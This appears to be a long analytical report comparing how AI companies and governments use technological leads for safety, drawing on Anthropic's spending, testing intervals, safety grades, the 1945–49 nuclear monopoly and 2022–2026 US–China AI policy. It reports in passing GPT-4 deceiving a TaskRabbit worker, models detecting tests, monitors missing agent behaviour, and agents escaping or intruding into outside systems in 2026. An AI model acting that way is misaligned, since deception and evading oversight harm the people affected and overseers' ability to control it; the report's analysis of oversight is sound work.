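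These figures give an upper limit on what Anthropic spends on computing power for safety research. If the July week was typical and all of the $10 billion had gone on research, 6% would be $600 million for the quarter. If half had, the figure would be $300 million, about 70% of what Anthropic spent on all its computing power and infrastructure in 2023. A fast-growing company can therefore spend many times more on safety while giving it the same small share.

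Anthropic could afford to spend more on safety research. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $1.8 billion in adjusted operating profit, and $131 billion on hand in October, before the share sale. Doubling the safety share of research computing would have cost at most another $600 million that quarter, about a third of that profit. But Anthropic has been short of chips, so the main sacrifice would be the training runs or customers it had to give up.

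Anthropic's share-listing documents disclose much more about its total finances than about its safety budget. Mowshowitz's ten main points from the filing include the company's cash, profits and commitments to buy computing power, but no figure for safety. According to the filing, Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its shareholders' interests with those of the people it affects and with its purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty doesn't set a minimum for safety spending.

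Epoch AI has also compared the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, in four categories: computing power for research, other computing power, staff and everything else. Even a reader with the full accounts would have trouble identifying spending on safety, because a safety researcher's salary counts as staff and the chips that researcher uses count as computing power for research.

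Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year. By October, the plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta added up to as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. The same four companies had spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Nobody has published what share of this spending goes to safety, and the totals include data centres for other companies' use and some spending unrelated to AI.

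### Staff and published research

None of the three leading companies regularly publishes a count of its safety staff. The public numbers mostly describe small groups. OpenAI's superalignment team had about 25 remaining members when the company disbanded it. In August 2024, Fortune reported Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that departures had cut OpenAI's AGI safety staff from about 30 people to about 16.

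Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer whose account appears in *On closed-door AI safety research*, wrote in July 2025 that many people there were developing safety systems. He saw more attention to practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, than to AI systems seeking power. His account gives a very different impression from Kokotajlo's, but both could be right because French-Owen used a broader definition of safety work and so counted different people.

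Departures are also hard to interpret because a researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic lowers one company's count and raises the other's without changing how many people in the world work on safety. Anthropic's transfers of about 150 engineers in the spring and more than 100 technical employees in November are better evidence, because the company took those people away from other work. But nobody can calculate what share of its effort those transfers represented without knowing how many technical staff it had in total and how long the transfers lasted.

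Counts of research papers describe the whole field better than they describe any one company. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found in *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) that about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. Most of the authors worked at universities or elsewhere outside the leading companies, so the 2% is weak evidence of what a leading company does. Papers also differ in importance, and one on a technique that every company adopts may matter more than a hundred others.

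The companies don't publish everything. French-Owen wrote that most of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished and that the company should do more to get it out. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, disagreed about extreme risks, saying that most of that research was published, though he added that his own freedom to publish might not be typical. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance when he tried to publish work that drew attention to such risks.

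The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that managers at Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers thought the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Two Anthropic researchers said their company was generally willing to publish safety research, though teams weighed the benefit against the effort. One of them said it was willing even when publication hurt it commercially.

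These accounts are mostly anonymous or come from a few people, and *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time, may explain most of the unpublished work. Some secrecy is sensible, since a paper on how to break a model's safeguards could help criminals. But the essay also raises the possibility that a company might keep a safety technique secret to be the only one with a safe product, which matters for the argument about careful leaders.

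In that case, safety research would add to the company's lead. Publishing the technique would give some of that lead away, because rivals could adopt it without paying for the research. The essay cites as a precedent a 2025 study of self-driving cars by Sandhaus and colleagues, in which people in the industry described safety data as a competitive advantage. One said that the first company to develop a solution is the first to reach the market.

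### From the end of training to release

Testing time has the longest record of these measures, though companies do not routinely publish the date training ended. The table gives the best available intervals. Several are limits worked out from the dates of other events, and the two shortest cover only the time testers had.

| Model | What the interval covers | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First Claude (Anthropic), 2022 to 2023 | End of training to first general access for outsiders | About 300 |
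| GPT-4 (OpenAI), 2022 to 2023 | End of training to launch | 195 to 225 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI), 2024 | Main safety tests | About 7 |
| o3 (OpenAI), 2025 | Time that some testers had | Under 7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), 2026 | End of training to access for selected partners | At most about 65 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 2026 | End of training to launch | Under 49 |

Anthropic was still training Mythos at some point in February and gave it to partners in early April, which sets the limit for that model. OpenAI was still developing GPT-6 Astra when it slowed the work down in August, less than seven weeks before the launch.

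The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had to fit the tests of GPT-4o into about a week. For o3, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups days to assess its newest models, down from months. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Testers using the same methods would not have found them in a week.

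OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. This is plausible, because a program can put thousands of dangerous questions to a model overnight and repeat the same test on every new version. AI systems have also become much better at checking other AI systems since 2023, so a week of testing in 2026 may cover more than a month did in 2023.

In August 2026, an automatic system at Anthropic checked more than a billion decisions by the company's own AI agents and blocked about one in every 47,000, according to IT之家. Another system reviewed what agents had already done and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 went to people.

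But people then see only one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and none of the behaviour the monitors miss. Automation is best at finding dangers that people have already thought to test for. ARC's testers gave GPT-4 an open-ended task, watched what it did, and caught it deceiving the TaskRabbit worker. Such tests still take time, and newer models are better at detecting when they are being tested.

A long interval between training and access doesn't guarantee good testing either. Outside testers never had the final version of GPT-4, despite its seven-month interval. Anthropic held back the first Claude mainly to avoid speeding up a race, so most of its 300 days weren't needed for tests. These intervals have shortened sharply since 2023, while the models have become far more dangerous, but the table doesn't measure how much less careful the testing became.

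Like OpenAI's record up to 2024, the table gives little support to the idea that a lead makes developers more patient. Astra's interval is longer than GPT-4o's, but it followed the summer's accidents.

### Grades and promises

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices about twice a year. Fortune (2025) reported that a panel of AI academics and governance experts graded eight companies for the December 2025 edition, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute's latest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers nine companies and six categories. *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, lists the categories as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability,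 and information sharing.

Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 points, a C+. OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that these scores do not certify that any particular model is safe in use. They reward good policies and openness about them, so a company that publishes little will do badly even if it is careful.

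The companies' ranking varies by category. OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers. In December 2025, every company got a D or an F for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. This category is the most relevant to the argument for a careful leader, and the leading companies had no good plan to show the reviewers.

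The index's reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These were the four highest-ranked companies, but some of the lower-ranked ones may never have made a commitment to pause that they could weaken.

The reviewers found a similar change in military work. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies gradually reversed their bans on military uses and looked for defence partnerships. Anthropic lost a lot by refusing to allow two military uses, but by then it had already moved some way from its earlier position.

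*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a more systematic audit, ranked companies in a different order. It turned the eight promises that companies made to the American government in 2023 into a detailed checklist and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%.

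The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 got zero. Some may have had decent security that they preferred not to describe, which would not have counted in the audit. The low scores are still surprising, because a company that could lose its lead to theft has a selfish reason to work on security as well as a public-spirited one.

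### Whether the leader scores better

Anthropic has come first in the Future of Life Institute's safety grades since well before it took the lead. The 2024 edition gave Anthropic a C and the other five companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI got its low grade even though it had been clearly ahead of its rivals until about the middle of that year.

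Wealth doesn't explain who comes first either. OpenAI's computing budget alone was around $17 billion in 2025, if the $50 billion it committed for 2026 was triple that. Anthropic's projected revenue and losses for 2025 imply total running costs of about $9.7 billion, before items such as depreciation. Google is much richer than either company and came third. Meta, also much richer than Anthropic, was sixth in December 2025 and fourth in July.

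The leading companies score better as a group than those behind them, and the same three took the top places in both recent editions. This could mean that success makes companies more careful. It could equally mean that large companies can pay people to write safety frameworks and answer surveys, or that journalists and governments watch the best-known companies more closely. There are only nine companies, and several of these advantages usually occur together, so the grades aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

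Comparing one company before and after it took the lead would be more informative, but even that is difficult because the money and the lead came at about the same time. OpenAI gained its lead and billions of dollars from Microsoft within a few months of each other, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled during the months it was taking the lead. Anthropic's grade rose by one step at most between December 2025 and July 2026, even though it became richer and, by most accounts, took the lead in that period.

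Anthropic could allow a better comparison by repeating its July measurement while its next pre-training run is on hold. If the safety share of its research computing rises well above 6%, the company will have used some of the delay for its stated purpose.

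## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American lead in atomic weapons was longer, less disputed and better documented than the leads of AI companies have been. The United States had the only atomic bombs in the world for four years, and the American and Soviet governments have since opened many of their files. American officials made one serious attempt to use that time to bring the technology under international control, while the country kept making bombs.

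### Carrying on without a rival

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 it was clear that the Germans had given up trying. Rotblat describes in *Rotblat Account* how he then asked to leave the laboratory at Los Alamos and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* states that he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

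Most of those who shared Rotblat's doubts told him they were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. He believed the majority had no such doubts and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

The war with Japan was a reason to continue, but some officials were already thinking beyond it. Four decades later, Rotblat recalled that General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, had said in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. A document from April 1945, almost three months before the first test, supports the general point. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, wrote that the country would be much safer, and peace more likely, if it "continues to lead" in atomic weapons.

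### How long they thought they had

Estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb ranged from two years to never. Groves favoured about ten years in September 1945, then said five to 20 in October and 15 to 20 in November, according to the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The physicist Leo Szilard said six years, and in 1946 his colleagues Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said five. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American wartime science, had come closer in September 1944, when they expected the lead to last no more than three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme.

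The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

Groves had better information than almost anyone, but it made his estimate of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb less accurate. He had secretly secured 97% of the world's known uranium, and he knew how hard it was to build the factories. Gordin thinks he was right about the obstacles, since getting uranium and building up industry slowed the Soviets most. But Groves did not allow for Stalin's power to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first, and he seems to have ignored Soviet spying on his own project.

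The predicted date of the first Soviet bomb also moved later as time passed. In July 1948, CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave President Truman mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. Truman therefore seemed to have about five years left, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb 13 months later. If he had stopped all work on the bomb for a year in July 1948, he would have expected to use a fifth of the remaining lead but would have used more than nine-tenths of it.

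This overconfidence may have helped discourage a preventive strike. Several American generals wanted to use force before the Soviets had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) suggests that policymakers were less tempted to strike because they thought the Soviets were years away from a bomb. The public was also tired of war, and the Air Force had few bombs and didn't know where to drop them.

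### The offer of international control

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, March 1946) set out the most detailed American plan. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson of the State Department, who chaired the committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who led the consultants who wrote it. The consultants assumed that the monopoly could not last, and expected the situation to change profoundly within five to 20 years.

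The consultants rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors. Power stations and bombs need the same uranium and many of the same plants, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended to do with them. A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also struggle to find a factory that used a process they had never heard of.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any country that ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants of their own.

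The plan called for national power stations to use "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed would be very hard to turn into a bomb. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that the idea was impractical.

Acheson's committee estimated part of the lead that the United States would lose under the plan. Sharing the information needed for the first talks might shorten a rival's five-year programme by as much as a year, a fifth of the lead. The committee seriously doubted that any rival could manage such a programme. Still, this is one of very few official estimates of how much of its lead a leader would lose by seeking safety.

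The United States would make most of its other concessions late. It would hand over its plants and knowledge in stages, and the plan did not require it to stop making bombs at the start. If the plan collapsed midway, the existing factories would still be on American soil.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposal and made several changes. He left more mining and refining to private companies, and demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators that the great powers could not veto. In his June 14 speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs once a system of control was in effective operation.

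The dispute over the veto took up a lot of time but probably mattered little. Acheson and the commentator Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, the United Nations would break down whatever its voting rules.

The order of steps in Baruch's plan mattered more. He wanted a survey of Soviet uranium first. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium, and that the Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Before Baruch, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had also put control of raw materials first and left the end of American bomb-making to later negotiation.

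Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, with disarmament first. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows from Stalin's papers that he agreed in November to add international inspection, but within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

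On December 30, 1946, the UN's atomic commission adopted a report containing Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further, and by early 1947 it had failed, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history.

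Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed even with better diplomacy. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

The failure is therefore weak evidence that the United States was unwilling to give up its monopoly. Some American officials clearly were willing, on terms that protected the country until the end. But by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

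### Bombs and tests during the talks

The United States could have stopped making bombs while it negotiated, without anyone else's agreement. According to Time's *The Atomic Age*, Groves wanted production to continue, at an estimated $500 million a year, until there was a workable international policy. The table shows the size of the stockpile, from Zaidi and Dafoe, alongside other events.

| Date | American bombs | Events |
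|---|---|---|
| January 1946 | About 7 | The United Nations sets up its atomic commission |
| End of 1947 | 13 | Hope of international control has gone |
| 1948 | 50 | The United States tests improved designs in the Pacific |
| 1949 | More than 100 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |

The project was struggling up to 1947, so the stockpile's slow growth in that period may not reflect restraint. Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that the project was losing key people every day because Congress had not settled its future. Once production recovered, the stockpile grew about eightfold in two years.

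Secrecy hid the shortage of bombs even from the people in charge. In January 1946, military planners assumed they had 196 bombs. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were. American leaders also overestimated how long their monopoly would last.

In July 1946, the military exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to see what they would do to warships. The first went off 17 days after Baruch's speech. The tests took place partly because the Navy and the Air Force were competing for a role in atomic war. The second bomb, which exploded underwater, covered the target ships in radioactive spray that crews could not wash off, and the military cancelled a third test. The military learned a good deal about radiation from the tests, although it had run them for military reasons.

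### Reactors and locks

The United States made some progress on safety in the narrower sense of preventing accidents and unauthorised use. In August 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body that took over from the Army the following January. The scientists spent much of their energy fighting to keep the military from running it. The historian Barton Bernstein, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, thinks they put far more effort into this fight in 1946 than into analysing the plans for international control.

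In 1947 the commission set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. To limit the harm from a serious reactor failure, the committee relied mainly on keeping reactors far from people. By 1950 it had a rule of thumb for the radius of the empty zone around a reactor. The radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, so a 40,000-kilowatt reactor needed a radius of two miles.

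The committee's objections to a large reactor near Chicago helped persuade the commission to build its test reactors in the Idaho desert instead. This is probably the clearest case in these years of the American programme accepting inconvenience and expense for safety. It did little to slow bomb production, which relied on other reactors at remote sites.

In June 1962, almost 13 years after the monopoly ended, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Locks were less necessary during the monopoly because the early bombs took many hours to assemble, crews stored the nuclear core separately, and civilians had custody of the stockpile. Locks became much more important when the military began to keep complete weapons ready for use and stationed thousands of them abroad.

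### The hydrogen bomb

Truman announced the Soviet test on September 23, 1949. Within weeks, Teller and others were pressing for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present opposed it. They argued that a weapon with no upper limit on its power would be useful mainly for killing civilians, and that atomic bombs were enough to deter the Soviets. Six thought the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb and could set an example by holding back. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. The committee also recommended making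 more atomic bombs.

Three of the five commissioners agreed with the committee. Truman overruled them on January 31, 1950, four months after he had announced the Soviet test. The supporters' best argument was that the Soviets would build the weapon anyway and might then have it alone. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet version, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

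The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviets tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months later, according to CIA historians quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Zaidi and Dafoe date the first Soviet hydrogen bomb to November 1955, when the Soviets tested a design closer to the American one. By either date, the United States led in hydrogen bombs for less time than it had in atomic bombs.

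### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

The monopoly lasted twice as long as the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted for the democracies in AI, and the United States used none of it to slow its weapons programme. When the monopoly ended, the government sped the programme up against the advice of the experts it had appointed. Google did something similar on a much smaller scale when it launched Bard over its reviewers' objections.

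The American government faced different pressures from those on AI companies. It had no customers, investors or share price to worry about, so a leader can evidently keep advancing without commercial pressure. It did face a Soviet army of about 175 divisions, and American officials saw the bomb as a substitute for the troops they had sent home. No AI company faces that kind of threat from a competitor. Each company is also only one of several in its country, and a government could order all of them to slow down together.

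Groves could hide the size of the stockpile from most of his own government and buy up the main raw material. AI companies can hide their unreleased models, but they sell access to the released ones and publish some of their research, so rivals can follow them more easily.

Everyone could also see what an atomic bomb did to a city, whereas people still disagree about how AI might cause a catastrophe. Even with the destruction in plain view, officials were not always honest about the bomb's dangers. Groves told senators that doctors considered death from radiation "a very pleasant way to die".

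The biggest difference is what a leader could do with extra time. An atomic bomb has no goals of its own, and the main danger was that governments would use it. The United States could reduce that danger only so far without Soviet agreement, however long its lead. An AI developer can spend months making its own model safer without anyone else's agreement, so the failure of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence about whether that time would be well spent.

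## The American lead over China in AI, 2022 to 2026

The United States has led China in AI since at least 2022, although this lead is much shorter than the American nuclear monopoly was. The government can't use the lead as a company can, because it doesn't train frontier models itself. It can require American developers to test their models or slow their development, fund safety research, or negotiate limits with China. It can also lengthen the lead, mainly by keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies.

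### Months behind in models, years behind in chips

*Situational Awareness* put the American lead at more than a year for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closing the gap.

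These comparisons cover only released models. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly holding back models far more powerful than their public ones, so the true gap may be longer, unless Chinese companies were holding back just as much.

China is much further behind in chips. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters Epoch tracked, and China had about 15%. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in its effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

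A country can be years behind in chips and only months behind in models because copying what worked at the frontier takes far fewer resources than discovering it. But the shortage of chips may matter more as AI takes over AI research, since a country will need chips both to train AI models and to run thousands of them as researchers.

Some of the best-known estimates of the American lead come from people with a stake in the answer. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" in AI, at a time when Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips there. Bessent was defending limits on those sales.

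### Four years of chip controls

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. In October, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The government was therefore working to extend the American lead in AI almost eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, when most of the public had not yet noticed a race.

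Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and the department restricted those too in October 2023. It extended the restrictions to advanced memory chips in December 2024.

President Trump's policy has been less consistent. In April 2025, his administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, but reversed the decision in July. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 was still the best chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence in November 2026, though Bessent said they had ordered few.

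The latest rule covers chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

### Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute

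In October 2023, the same month as the second round of chip controls, Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). It required American developers to tell the government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including how they protected its weights and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was about five times the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, so the rule was aimed at future models.

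The order gave agencies a long list of tasks, and they reported completing every one due within 270 days on time, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). But the order did not let the government block or delay a dangerous model. Companies had to spend some staff time on reports, which would have barely reduced the American lead.

The Commerce Department also created the US AI Safety Institute to test models and develop testing standards. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, became its head of AI safety in 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not delay a release if a model did badly in testing.

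Congress provided $10 million for the institute in 2024. At $250,000 a year per employee, that would have paid for 40 people and left nothing for computers. OpenAI alone spent about 500 times as much on computing power for research that year. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls had a budget of about $191 million, although its work covers far more than AI chips.

The United Kingdom spent more on safety without having a lead. Its institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, has had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The institute's tests of Mythos and GPT-5.5 gave outsiders some of their best evidence about those models. A country can evidently do useful testing without a lead, but it needs the leading companies to give it access to their models.

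### The turn towards winning in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he signed his own, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

In June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre continued to test models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. But it also had to assess rival countries' AI systems and guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

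The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July. Trump signed three orders to accompany it, which Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) summarises. One sped up the building of data centres, another promoted exports of American AI, and the third told agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first. None dealt with the risk of losing control of AI.

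Still, the plan kept some safety work. It called for testing frontier models and improving the federal response to AI incidents, alongside stricter enforcement of chip controls. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) noted in a hearing document that many recommendations in an earlier bipartisan House report, including more AI evaluations, matched the plan. The largest change was that developers of frontier models were no longer federally required to report their tests.

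### From Mythos to the Accord

According to Axios, the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos jolted the administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper in April 2026. By early May, the White House was considering a working group that could oversee tests of powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute called this a possible "significant pivot" in a statement published in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026).

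Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight in May because of concerns about the policy, then signed an order on June 2, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes an order meant to reduce "burdensome regulation", protect computer systems from attack, and protect American technology from theft.

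In August, officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to review a testing framework based on the order. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies could submit advanced models for government tests up to 30 days before public release. Testing could delay a release by a month, but it would not delay the company's own use of the model.

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly broken into outside systems. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. The signatories represented Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, which sets out four layers of control:

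1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

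The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord created no new legal requirements but left open the possibility of a later law, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

The outside audits improve on self-assessment, but their scope is narrow. The auditor has to judge whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that work as planned. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models.

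*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. In his September essay, Amodei had proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The Accord began work on the standards but included no such limits.

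The Accord has had only two months to take effect. METR and Redwood Research's October review of OpenAI's internal systems is the kind of outside scrutiny the Accord's third layer calls for. But OpenAI had its own reasons to invite the review after its agents escaped, so it is weak evidence that the Accord changed anything.

### The incident channel with China

Four days before the Accord, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the agreement also included faster work on military crisis communications. The two governments had held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and later that year Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

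The two governments described the dialogue in almost identical words, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump nevertheless said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Bessent expected the November talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, but China's public summary did not mention this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what should happen after an alert.

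In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, the United States would have had to decide whether to warn China, and China whether to believe that the intrusion was an accident. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

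Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. That helps to explain why they could reach it, because neither country has to slow its AI research to keep a person in charge of a major military operation.

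Trump and Xi were further apart on broader rules. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi had less to lose from common limits because China was behind. The disputes over chips and export controls also remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

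### Whether export controls buy time for safety

Amodei makes the best-known argument that chip export controls improve AI safety. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. The argument holds only if the controls lengthen the lead and someone uses the extra time for safety.

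There is decent evidence that chip restrictions hold back Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

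If each of Moonshot's releases came as close to the frontier as before, its newest model would on average be six months old instead of three, so the company would fall about three months further behind. That is a useful amount of time, about twice as long as Anthropic's November training delay.

The effect of the controls may not last, because they give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips. The controls may also make it harder to reach an agreement on slowing down, since China sees them as an attempt to hold it back.

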